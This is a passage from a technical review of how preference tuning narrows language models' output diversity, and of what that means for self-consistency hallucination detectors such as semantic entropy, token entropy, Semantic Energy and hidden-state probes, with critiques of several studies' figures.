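After tuning, Qwen3-14B's answers fell into a single group on 57 of the 200 questions, up from two questions before tuning. Both versions had the same architecture and rounding, so neither can explain the increase. The other chat models had much lower rates. Mistral-7B-Instruct had the same rate as Qwen's base model, and the finished Tülu 3 model gave a single group of answers on one question. Liu concludes that the severity depends on the model family and the training recipe, and advises developers to measure the rate on their own model. The models also differ in size, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap between Qwen and the others comes from the recipe.

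The first 200 questions also seem easier for the detector than the rest. Across all 790 questions that Liu used, Qwen3-14B's single-cluster rate was 40%, which implies a rate of about 44% on the other 590.

### SFT or preference tuning

In the abstract, Liu attributes the collapse to DPO rather than SFT, based on the Zephyr models. The models' single-cluster rate rose from 0% to 1.5% (three of 200 questions) after SFT and to 4.0% (eight questions) after DPO. The five-question difference between SFT and DPO is too small to rule out chance. The average number of clusters is a steadier measure because it uses all 200 questions. It fell by 0.65 during SFT and by 0.62 during DPO, so the two stages contributed about equally.

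In the Tülu 3 models, the average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 during SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. Liu found no significant difference between the base model and the finished one (p = 0.43). Because Liu tested DPO and RLVR together, we can't tell which of them caused the increase. Qwen3-14B lost the most diversity, but its developers published no SFT-only version, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that loss occurred at each stage.

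Karouzos and colleagues studied two lines of Olmo 3 models that were better suited to this question. Both lines, Instruct and Think, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, but with different data. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, which the researchers removed before comparing answers. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers on TruthfulQA, where the base model scored 0.353.

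| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |
| Think | 0.119 | 0.074 | 0.075 |

Averaged over 15 tasks, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line, and DPO removed another 4%. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38% and DPO another 23%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. The Think examples came from two teacher models and the Instruct examples from a wider range of sources, so the Think model had little diversity left to lose when DPO began.

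The Instruct line also shows that SFT can restore variety. Its SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model, and raised the distance on TruthfulQA from 0.119 to 0.327. This fits the argument that the SFT loss pulls a model towards the spread of its examples, narrow or wide. But the two data sets differ in more than the number of teachers, since the Instruct examples contain no reasoning traces. Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the reasoning format was responsible by making the Think model answer directly. Its distance on TruthfulQA rose only from 0.075 to 0.089, so the narrowing was in the model's weights. They didn't train models that differed only in the number of teachers, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

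RLVR had mixed effects. On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct model's embedding distance from 0.105 to 0.141, and RLVR then cut it to 0.078. But when the Olmo developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO, the resulting models kept 93% of its diversity on average. This training had no KL penalty, which in theory makes the optimum most concentrated. The models probably stayed diverse because training stopped far from that optimum. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model.

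### What counts as the same answer

All of Liu's comparisons between models use letter overlap, which is a poor guide to whether two answers agree. "Toronto is the capital of Canada" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" share 22 of their 33 distinct character pairs, counting spaces and ignoring capitals, so the method scores their overlap at 0.67 and treats them as the same answer. "Ottawa" alone shares only five of 27 pairs with the second sentence, an overlap of 0.19, so the method treats those two as different. It can miss real disagreement between answers with the same sentence structure and report disagreement between answers that differ only in length.

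The measured loss of diversity depends on how answers are grouped. On the full set of 790 questions, Qwen3-14B's answers all fell into one group for 40% of questions when grouped by letter overlap and for 79% when grouped by embeddings. For 322 questions, the answers formed several groups by letter overlap but only one by embeddings. Liu takes this to mean that the model rephrases a single answer, and that letter overlap understates the loss of diversity.

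Grouping answers by entailment lowers the single-cluster rate. Liu also grouped the answers to the first 200 questions with three inference classifiers, requiring each answer to imply the other, which is close to the original method of Kuhn and colleagues. The single-cluster rate was only 6.0% to 9.0%, compared with 28.5% by letter overlap on the same answers. In a further check on questions where embeddings had found a single group, an average of only 19% of answer pairs implied each other.

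Liu argues that entailment is too strict. Two answers can both say that watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body, but if only one mentions fibre, the other doesn't entail it. The objection is reasonable, and it applies equally to a real detector that uses entailment. Such a detector would give its lowest risk score on 6% to 9% of these questions, not 28.5% or 79%. Sorting the answers into more groups may not help it, though, because a difference over fibre is little evidence of whether the seeds are harmless. In Liu's tests, the entailment-based scores separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

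The single-cluster rate depends as much on the similarity threshold as on the clustering method. With embeddings on the 200 questions, the rate fell from 95.5% at a threshold of 0.70 to 18.0% at 0.95. With letter overlap, it fell from 59% at 0.2 to 28.7% at 0.6. These figures come from the appendix. In the main text, the letter-overlap rate rises from 28% at a threshold of 0.3 to 55% at 0.5, which can't be right for a fixed set of answers because a stricter threshold can split clusters but can't merge them.

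Two other checks are weaker than Liu suggests. On 50 questions answered by Mistral-7B-Instruct, one embedding model gave a single-cluster rate of 78% and another gave 92%. Liu treats this as independent confirmation, but the correlation between the two models' cluster counts across questions was only 0.033, so the counts hardly matched on which questions had more varied answers. Similar overall rates are of little use for a detector, which has to rank individual questions.

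Liu also tested the effect of rounding the weights. On 30 questions, at a letter-overlap threshold of 0.6, the same Mistral model had a single-cluster rate of 63.3% with 4-bit weights and 26.7% with 8-bit weights. Liu emphasizes the stricter threshold of 0.7, where both versions had a rate of 6.7%. The 63.3% is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, in which this model's answers formed a single cluster on only two of 200 questions at the looser threshold of 0.4. The 19 questions out of 30 with a single cluster at 0.6 should also have one at 0.4, so the two experiments must have differed in some way that Liu doesn't explain.

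Despite these problems, the difference between Qwen3-14B's base and chat versions is too large to dismiss, because Liu treated both the same way. The absolute rates are much less reliable, since the figure of 40% of questions comes from one model, one grouping method and one threshold.

### Longer answers

The 40-token cap also affects the rate. Liu raised it for Qwen3-14B on 50 questions, again using letter overlap. The single-cluster rate fell from 32% at 40 tokens to 10% at 100 and 8% at 200, while the average number of clusters rose from 3.02 to 8.30. Liu also reports that five questions stayed in a single cluster at all three lengths, but the 8% rate at 200 tokens corresponds to only four.

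The abstract, however, gives a rate of 33.5% at 200 tokens, which comes from a different experiment that used Mistral-7B-Instruct, 200 questions and embeddings with a threshold of 0.85. The same model's rate was 1.0% with letter overlap at 40 tokens. The abstract compares the 33.5% with 0% for the base model, but the 0% comes from the letter-overlap experiment, so the comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the grouping method. Liu also describes the 33.5% as a drop from 79% at 40 tokens, but the 79% is for a different model, Qwen3-14B.

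For letter overlap, the like-for-like result is the fall from 32% to 8%, which may reflect longer answers rather than more disagreement between them. Answers averaged 115 words under the 200-token cap but only 27 under the 40-token cap, which suggests that many of the shorter ones were cut off after the opening sentence or two. A chat model usually answers a factual question first and then elaborates, and the elaborations vary even when the answer doesn't. Liu accepts that part of the fall is a mechanical effect of length on letter overlap. The short cap may therefore come closer to measuring agreement on the answer, while the results under the long cap show how easily a detector that compares whole texts can wrongly count elaboration as disagreement.

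Questions with short factual answers partly avoid this problem. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions drawn from Google searches, Liu found a single-cluster rate of 58% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, using embeddings and a cap of 100 tokens. One of the questions whose answers all fell into a single cluster asked what language people speak in Cuba. Answers to a question like that should agree, but we can't tell from a single-cluster rate whether they agree on the correct answer or on an error.

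### Nine groups in ten samples

The base models' ten samples fell into more than nine groups on average, but much of this variety could be noise. Liu, after reading some of the answers, describes it as real diversity in the model's knowledge. If so, tuning destroyed a great deal of useful information.

One reason for doubt is that Tülu 3's finished chat model also averaged 9.31 groups, and it is unlikely that it gave nine conflicting accounts of what happens to watermelon seeds. Differences in wording can apparently push the count close to the top of the scale. Another reason is that Kuhn and colleagues, using entailment grouping and short trivia answers, found fewer than four meanings on average in ten samples from the base model OPT-30B, even when the model was wrong. The model and questions were different, but the result shows that a base model doesn't have to produce nine meanings in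 ten samples.

High diversity doesn't always help a detector either. Qwen's base model had an average semantic entropy of 2.16, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten samples. Most questions must therefore have scored near the top of the scale, which makes them hard to rank by risk. The fall from 9.26 groups to 3.58 may have removed some useful disagreement, but it also removed variation that had little to do with knowledge.

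### Fewer plausible next tokens

It is possible to measure concentration without grouping answers at all. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, worked directly with next-token probabilities. Their measure, the branching factor, is

B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole outputs, in natural-log units, and N is the output length in tokens. It gives the effective number of choices at each step. A model that always chose evenly among six tokens would have a branching factor of 6, and one with no choice at all would have a branching factor of 1.

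Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor, the effective number of choices for the next token, in Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. They used 50 samples per prompt, at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9, on tasks that included multiple-choice reasoning, news writing and stories. Chat models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where it could reach a factor of ten, for example from 12 to 1.2. With only two possible tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 would mean that one had a probability of about 96%. If the drop from 12 to 1.2 held for five tokens, it would reduce the effective number of different openings from about 249,000 to about 2.5.

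This is strong evidence of concentration, and it doesn't depend on how "the same answer" is defined. But it concerns tokens, and many of the lost choices may be ways of starting a sentence. Yang and colleagues propose that tuning steers a model towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already produce. In support, they found that giving a base model a short opening in the style of a chat model also quickly lowered its branching factor.

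A chat model could therefore lose most of its possible openings and still answer Ottawa in some samples and Toronto in others. It could also keep many phrasings that all lead to Toronto. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* treats token-level and output-level diversity as separate quantities for a similar reason, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently. The branching factor shows that tuning leaves a model with fewer likely continuations, but a self-consistency detector depends on whether the sampled answers agree.

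### Removing poor answers and merging good ones

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that much of the apparent loss is harmless. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 contested questions, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. They drew five samples per question at a temperature of 0.5. As in other studies, the chat model's samples resembled each other more, with average word overlap on the contested questions rising from 0.17 to 0.36.

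To see what had been lost, Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge how helpful each base-model answer was and how fully a chat-model answer covered its content. The answers with the most uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, and some weren't proper answers, such as a block of data in a programming format. Helpful content usually appeared in the chat model's answer, which on the contested questions was about eleven times as long as the base model's. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning filters out poor answers and combines the content of several good ones into a single response.

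The part of this explanation about merging hardly applies to short factual answers. A long reply about the pay gap can present both sides, but a reply that names only one city leaves out the other candidates. A model could still convey them by saying that it is unsure between Ottawa and Toronto, but Lake and colleagues didn't test factual questions of this kind.

The filtering half applies more directly. If the base model's ten samples include two irrelevant texts and a block of code, removing them lowers the number of groups and probably improves the detector. Such filtering probably explains some of the drop in Liu's figures. But filtering for helpfulness can leave wrong answers in place, because an answer such as "Toronto" can be clear, relevant and well formed and still be wrong. Lake and colleagues remark that an ideal model would return the single correct answer to a mathematics problem,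 not a range of wrong ones, but this justifies uniformity only when the surviving answer is correct.

Their own results also confirm that answers vary less between samples, which is the loss that matters to a detector. They sorted the answers to the contested questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The chat model answered "both" far more often than the base model, and its five samples took the same position more consistently. Each answer may therefore give a reader a fuller picture than before, but a detector that compares several answers has less variation to measure.

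Karouzos and colleagues tried to measure how much of the lost diversity was real narrowing and how much was the removal of errors. They measured diversity among all outputs and then among correct outputs only. If the loss disappears when wrong outputs are excluded, tuning was mainly removing errors. On three mathematics benchmarks, 57% to 64% of the loss remained among correct outputs, and on one instruction-following benchmark 83% remained, so these results leaned towards real narrowing. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained. They conclude that both sides of the debate are right, in proportions that vary by task.

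Losing diversity among correct solutions to a mathematics problem doesn't affect a self-consistency vote, because they all have the same final answer. To catch errors, a detector needs wrong answers to differ from one another, or at least to compete with the right one. Neither Lake and colleagues nor this split measures how varied the wrong answers are before and after tuning.

In all the models that Karouzos and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA, the most common of 16 sampled answers was correct less often than the single greedy answer. They attribute this to models settling on the misconception that a question targets, and say that lost diversity amplifies the error. Choosing the most common answer also hurt the base model's accuracy, so some of these misconceptions must have been dominant before tuning.

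## Wrong answers that every sample repeats

A self-consistency detector gives its lowest risk score to a wrong answer that every sample repeats. If each of N samples independently gives that answer with probability p, the chance that they all do is p^N.

| Probability of the answer | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
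| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If a model gives an answer with probability p = 0.9, going from five samples to twenty cuts the chance that every sample repeats it from 59% to 12%. At p = 0.99, the same increase cuts the chance only from 95% to 82%. When p is close to 1, the chance that all N samples repeat the answer, p^N, is roughly 1 − N(1 − p), so each extra sample adds only about 1 − p to the chance of seeing a different answer. An even chance of seeing at least one different answer requires 69 samples at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Such disagreement helps detect errors only if correct answers produce less of it. If the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to another both have a probability of 0.99, no number of samples can separate them.

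Measurements show the same diminishing returns. On TruthfulQA, Liu found that Qwen3-14B's answers formed a single group on 46.3% of questions with three samples, 41.9% with five, and 40.0% with either seven or ten. If those answers typically had a probability of 0.9, the rate would have roughly halved between three samples and ten. The plateau suggests that most of them had a probability very close to 1, although Liu's grouping method may also contribute, since an extra sample can link two previously separate groups. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested Google's small Gemma-3 1B model on GSM8K. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.791 with three samples to 0.865 with five, and was 0.862 with ten.

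### A ceiling on the AUROC

Unanimous errors limit how good a detector can be, and the limit has a simple formula. Suppose that a share w of the wrong answers and a share c of the correct answers have zero entropy. Now pick one wrong and one correct answer at random. With probability 1 − w, the wrong answer has some entropy, and in the best case it outranks every correct answer. With probability w, its entropy is zero. It then ties with the correct answer if that is unanimous too, which has a probability of c and counts as half, and otherwise it ranks lower. The AUROC is therefore at most

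1 − w + wc/2

With w = 0.4 and c = 0.8, the AUROC ceiling is 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76. The AUROC falls to 0.64 in the worst case, where the remaining wrong answers all rank below the remaining correct ones. If entropy does not help separate wrong answers from correct ones among the non-unanimous questions, the AUROC is 0.70, halfway between these values. A detector that checks only whether the samples are unanimous has the same AUROC, and the general formula for it is (1 + c − w)/2.

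Preference tuning can raise c as well as w, so the net effect can go either way. The following shares are invented, but they show how much depends on which answers become unanimous:

| | w | c | AUROC from unanimity alone | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| After tuning, mostly correct answers unanimous | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| After tuning, most answers of both kinds unanimous | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

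In the second row, the ceiling is a fifth lower, but unanimity is a better sign of correctness than before. A detector with an AUROC of 0.65 before tuning would probably improve, while one with 0.85 would certainly get worse. In the third row, almost any useful detector would get worse. A single-cluster rate combines w and c, so it can't distinguish these cases.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured w, the share of wrong answers whose samples all fall into one group. Their tests covered seven data sets and four chat models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Most tests used ten samples per prompt. The share ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial reports full of similar names and figures. With w = 0.99, the ceiling is 0.505 even if every correct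 answer is unanimous. Semantic entropy scored 0.504 on these summaries with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.492 with GPT-5.4.

On AmbigQA, the ceiling is between 0.61 and 0.81, depending on c, and the two models scored 0.63 and 0.62. Unanimous errors may not be the main problem there, because correct answers can vary too. For example, one question is about the number of jurors in a criminal trial, which depends on the jurisdiction, so 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable.

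Some of the apparent unanimity arises because Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers using embeddings, which can place two texts close together even if they differ in a crucial figure. In one of their examples, a wrong answer differed from the expected one only in the year of a date. They also tried Von Neumann entropy, which uses the similarities between samples directly instead of sorting the samples into groups. With GPT-5.4, this measure scored 0.750 on the financial summaries and 0.774 on reading amounts from handwritten cheques, compared with 0.492 and 0.500 for standard semantic entropy. The grouping must have hidden differences between the samples. But with GPT-4.1-mini, Von Neumann entropy scored only 0.468 and 0.581, so it doesn't reliably fix the problem.

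### How detectors fare on self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues studied these errors by taking a model's greedy answer to each question and drawing 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched its meaning, according to an inference classifier. They called every other wrong answer an inconsistent error. Llama-3.1-70B graded the answers, and people who checked 300 of its grades disagreed with one.

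The low temperature makes unanimity more common. Suppose one token decides the answer, and the model's two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the more likely candidate to 0.94, and the chance that 15 samples all choose it rises from 3.5% to 40%. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) similarly reports that a Mistral model gave more wrong answers with high certainty, as measured by semantic entropy, at 0.5 than at 1. For some of the errors in Tan and colleagues' study, the samples would probably have given several different answers at the higher temperature.

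The study counted both kinds of error in nine chat models: Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors, but a larger share of them were unanimous, which corresponds to a higher w.

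To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of the eight combinations of four models and two data sets. One set contained self-consistent errors and the other inconsistent errors, in equal numbers and alongside equal numbers of correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the eight combinations.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Drop |
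|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.33–0.47 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Self-assessment | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Probe, trained on the other data set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Probe, trained on the same data set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.06–0.14 |

Token probability here is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. In self-assessment, often called P(True), the experimenters show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability it gives to "True" as the confidence. A probe is a small neural network trained to predict correctness from the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while processing the answer.

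Semantic entropy's failure on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from the definition. If every wrong answer is unanimous, w is 1 and the ceiling is c/2, which can't exceed 0.5. The few results slightly above 0.5 may reflect a separate draw, because Tan and colleagues computed the entropy from ten samples instead of 15. The other test set contains no unanimous errors, so it overstates how well the detector would do on a realistic mixture, which would score somewhere in between. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.52 and 0.92 on the two TriviaQA sets, so an equal mix of the two kinds of error would give about 0.72.

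The drops for the other methods are more informative because the definition doesn't force them. A wrong answer that the model repeats also tends to have high token probabilities, and the model is more likely to label it correct when prompted. Even the probes lost accuracy, though they kept much more of it than the other methods did. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026), a study of how consistent models are across prompts, also found that detection techniques detect consistency and not correctness. Self-consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. Only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's recurred as the same self-consistent errors in Llama-3.1-70B, and adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every comparison.

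The study can't show whether preference tuning causes these repeated wrong answers, because all nine models were chat models and none was compared with its base model or an SFT-only version. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training may be responsible, and leave the question to controlled experiments.

Base models make confident errors too. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model consistently answers correctly under one prompt but gets wrong under another with the same meaning. Both base and instruction-tuned models gave some of these wrong answers with high certainty. Lack of knowledge can't explain such errors, and neither can preference tuning alone. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports that certainty predicted errors less well in instruction-tuned models than in base models, which suggests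 that tuning worsens a problem that pretraining created.

### Token entropy when the samples agree

Even when every sample agrees, the model's probabilities contain information that the samples don't. Suppose two answers each depend on one token, with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.99 in the second. Ten samples will often be unanimous for both. But if a single alternative has the remaining probability, the entropy at that position is 0.33 nats in the first answer and 0.06 nats in the second. One run of the model is enough to compute it.

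Averaging over all the answer's tokens shrinks this difference. In a 20-token answer, a gap of 0.27 at the decisive token changes the average by only about 0.013, and uncertainty about how to phrase the rest can easily outweigh that.

Liu compared token entropy with several sampling methods on TruthfulQA, using Qwen3-14B's chat version:

| Detector | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 790 | 0.599 |
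| SelfCheckGPT variant, comparing embeddings | 790 | 0.588 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by letter overlap | 790 | 0.548 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by embeddings | 790 | 0.542 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by inference classifiers | 200 | 0.501–0.512 |
| Self-assessment | 790 | 0.427 |

On the 40% of questions where letter overlap put all ten answers into one group, semantic entropy necessarily scored 0.500, while token entropy scored 0.603. On the remaining questions, the two scored nearly the same, at 0.572 and 0.587. So most of token entropy's advantage came from the questions with only one answer group, as expected from the argument.

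An AUROC of 0.603 is still low. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two normal curves of equal width, a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of the right answers would catch about 18% of the wrong ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Liu's results for selective answering are similarly modest. When the system declined to answer the riskier half of the questions, as ranked by token entropy and two other signals that take little compute (combined AUROC 0.601), accuracy rose from 55.1% to 61.0%, a gain that few users would accept in exchange for losing half of the answers.

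Token entropy's lead over semantic entropy is statistically significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.033 and 0.040 for the two versions tested on all 790 questions, but its lead over the SelfCheckGPT variant is not (p = 0.65). So even for a model that repeats itself this much, a method that compares samples did about as well as token entropy. Token entropy's clearer advantage is that it needs only one answer, while the SelfCheckGPT variant needs six.

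The exact size of the gain is also doubtful. Liu's overall AUROCs for token entropy with this model on TruthfulQA range from 0.490 to 0.599 across the paper's analyses, a spread of 0.11, which is about twice token entropy's lead over semantic entropy. Changing only the grading method, from word overlap to a small Llama model, raised the figure from 0.571 to 0.599. The Llama grader agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers only 77% of the time.

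Liu also found that token entropy worked in half of TruthfulQA's 24 categories (AUROC 0.658) but was inverted in the other half (0.395), where wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than right ones. That would make sense for popular misconceptions. But sorting small, noisy categories by whether they score above 0.5 will produce one good group and one bad group even if the signal is worthless in all of them. Liu's cross-validation doesn't fully remove this problem because it still tests each category on its own questions, and Liu concedes that fixing the split in advance would have been safer.

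According to Liu, token entropy survives because tuning removes variety between samples but leaves much of the uncertainty within each answer. The measurements on the Zephyr models don't support this well. From the base model to the DPO model, average token entropy fell from 1.175 to 0.776, or 66% of its original value, while the average number of groups in ten samples fell to 86% of its original value. Tuning therefore reduced token entropy proportionally more than variety between samples. Neither percentage shows whether the remaining entropy or variety differs between right and wrong answers.

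The evidence from Pawar and colleagues is more encouraging. Their TopK score adds the average entropy over the few most likely tokens at each position to the variance between samples in average log-probability. The variance can reflect differences in confidence between ten answers that all mean the same thing. Among questions whose samples formed a single group, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven data sets. The exception was SQuAD, in which the model finds answers in a given passage.

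Depending on the data set, 21% to 56% of these unanimous wrong answers still scored below the median right answer. With an uninformative score, about 50% would fall below that median, so TopK was quite useful on some data sets and useless on others. When the tuned model is confident at every token of a wrong answer, its own probabilities give little sign of the error. This is one reason to try other evidence, such as the base model's score for the same answer.

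Over all questions, TopK outperformed standard semantic entropy on every data set with GPT-5.4 and on six of seven with GPT-4.1-mini. For finance and law questions, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.72 with GPT-5.4 and to 0.75 with GPT-4.1-mini. These gains are several times larger than Liu's. The GPT-5.4 results are more surprising because OpenAI's API returned only one candidate per token, which reduces the entropy part of TopK to zero. Only the variance between samples remains, so this version still requires repeated sampling.

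Asking the model to judge its own answer is a fallback with mixed results. In Tan and colleagues' study, self-assessment detected self-consistent errors better than token probability did in six of eight comparisons. Liu found that it did worse than chance on TruthfulQA, where the model labeled 89.7% of its answers true but 41.9% were correct. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions behind these questions is likely to label it true.

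### Semantic Energy

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, proposed a score for the case where all samples agree. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The conversion is

p(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(x′))

where z(x) is the logit of token x. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities contain no information about the overall level of the logits. If two tokens have logits of 20 and 15, the first has a probability of 0.993. Logits of 10 and 5 give exactly the same probability. Ma and colleagues argue that the level is informative, because it tends to be higher for inputs that resemble the training data.

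The method starts like semantic entropy, by drawing several answers and grouping them by meaning. It then computes an energy for each group:

U = −(1/n) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t z(x_t)

The inner sum runs over the T_i tokens of answer i, the outer sum runs over the answers in the group, and n is the number of samples. High logits give low energy, which the method treats as a sign of reliability. In the two-token example above, the energies would be −20 and −10, although any score based on probabilities would be the same for both. If all samples fall into one group, U is the negative of their average logit and can still differ between questions.

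Ma and colleagues tested the score with Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese. Their results show how serious the blind spot can be. Among questions with a single group of answers, the share of wrong answers ranged from 14% for ERNIE on TriviaQA to 44% for Qwen on CSQA. On these questions, where semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.500, Semantic Energy did better:

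| Model and data set | Single-group questions | All questions, semantic entropy | All questions, Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.667 | 0.716 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.621 | 0.696 | 0.748 |
| ERNIE, CSQA | 0.589 | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 0.658 | 0.751 | 0.810 |

The Semantic Energy paper reports an average improvement of more than 13% on single-group questions, meaning 13 percentage points, from 0.500 to about 0.634. Liu reads this as a relative improvement, to about 0.565, and so concludes that token entropy's 0.603 is comparable or better. The correct figure puts Semantic Energy slightly ahead, but the two results come from different models and data sets, so they don't show which score is better. Over all questions, Semantic Energy's gain was three to six points.

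The improvement is real but limited. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correct answers, Semantic Energy still accepted 80% to 88% of wrong answers on single-group questions, compared with the 95% that random guessing would accept.

Ma and colleagues used semantic entropy as their only outside baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the level of the logits and how much any token-based score would achieve. In the two-token example, the entropies are equal but the energies are not. This disproves Liu's claim that all scores based on logits must rank unanimous questions in the same order, which would have made the distinction irrelevant. Testing whether the difference helps on real questions requires a direct comparison.

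Using the level of the logits also has a weak theoretical basis. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss doesn't determine this level, and that logits behave like energies only because of side effects of initialization and regularization. Those side effects could differ between models, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. The method also needs raw logits, but many commercial interfaces provide log-probabilities at most.

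### When disagreement is the better signal

Token scores shouldn't replace semantic entropy where samples do disagree. In their main test on 250 GSM8K problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.871 for semantic entropy and only 0.647 for the average token log-probability. Counting the calculation steps in the reference solution scored 0.649, so token probability identified errors no better than a rough measure of difficulty. Averaging over a long solution may hide the few steps where the model was unsure. Combining semantic entropy with token probability on the same 250 problems gave 0.852, slightly worse than semantic entropy alone. On 150 other problems, semantic entropy scored 0.863.

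Tan and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Semantic entropy did better than token probability in all eight comparisons on inconsistent errors, but worse in seven of eight on self-consistent errors. This suggests using semantic entropy when the samples form several groups and a token score when they form one. Pawar and colleagues built such a detector, which scores single-group questions with a classifier trained on token features. It came first in only three of 26 combinations of model and data set. This may be partly because it has to put entropies and classifier outputs, which measure different things, on one scale of risk.

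A second classifier, which used both kinds of evidence on every question, came first or tied for first in 11 combinations and was within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20. It needs labelled right and wrong answers from the same task, which removes one of the main attractions of self-consistency detectors. The rankings are also uncertain, because each data set had at most 200 questions and the leading method's confidence interval always overlapped with at least one competitor's.

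Long answers create a further problem for both signals. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tracked unsupported claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. Token entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another than for the first in a run, and these follow-on claims were almost four times as common. For example, once an answer has named Toronto as the capital of Canada, most continuations will also place the parliament there, so a detector that samples only the continuation will find agreement.

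Chakrabarti compares semantic entropy only among unsupported claims. If true claims late in an answer also have lower entropy, a detector that compares claims at similar positions could still rank true and unsupported claims correctly. If they don't, late errors will look safer than many true claims, and it would be sensible to check each claim without the earlier text in the prompt.

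## Detectors on base models and on their chat versions

Chat models repeat some of their wrong answers in every sample, but only a comparison with the same models before tuning can show how much of this repetition is due to tuning. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported that large base models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions and that RLHF damaged this calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) plotted confidence against accuracy and showed that the two matched closely before tuning but not after. More recent studies extend the comparison to free-form answers, for which developers need self-consistency detectors.

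### Calibration before and after tuning

Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration by majority vote. They gave each model five worked examples, drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, and took the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. They counted the model as right if that meaning was correct. The questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics) and SimpleQA (factual questions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o find hard). They ran more than 650 evaluations, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and three styles of answer.

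Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a full sentence, and model size made little difference. Many chat models were overconfident, some extremely so. For the two direct answer styles on OpenMathInstruct-2, the base version of Qwen3-14B had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.03, while the chat version had errors of about 0.50 and 0.95.

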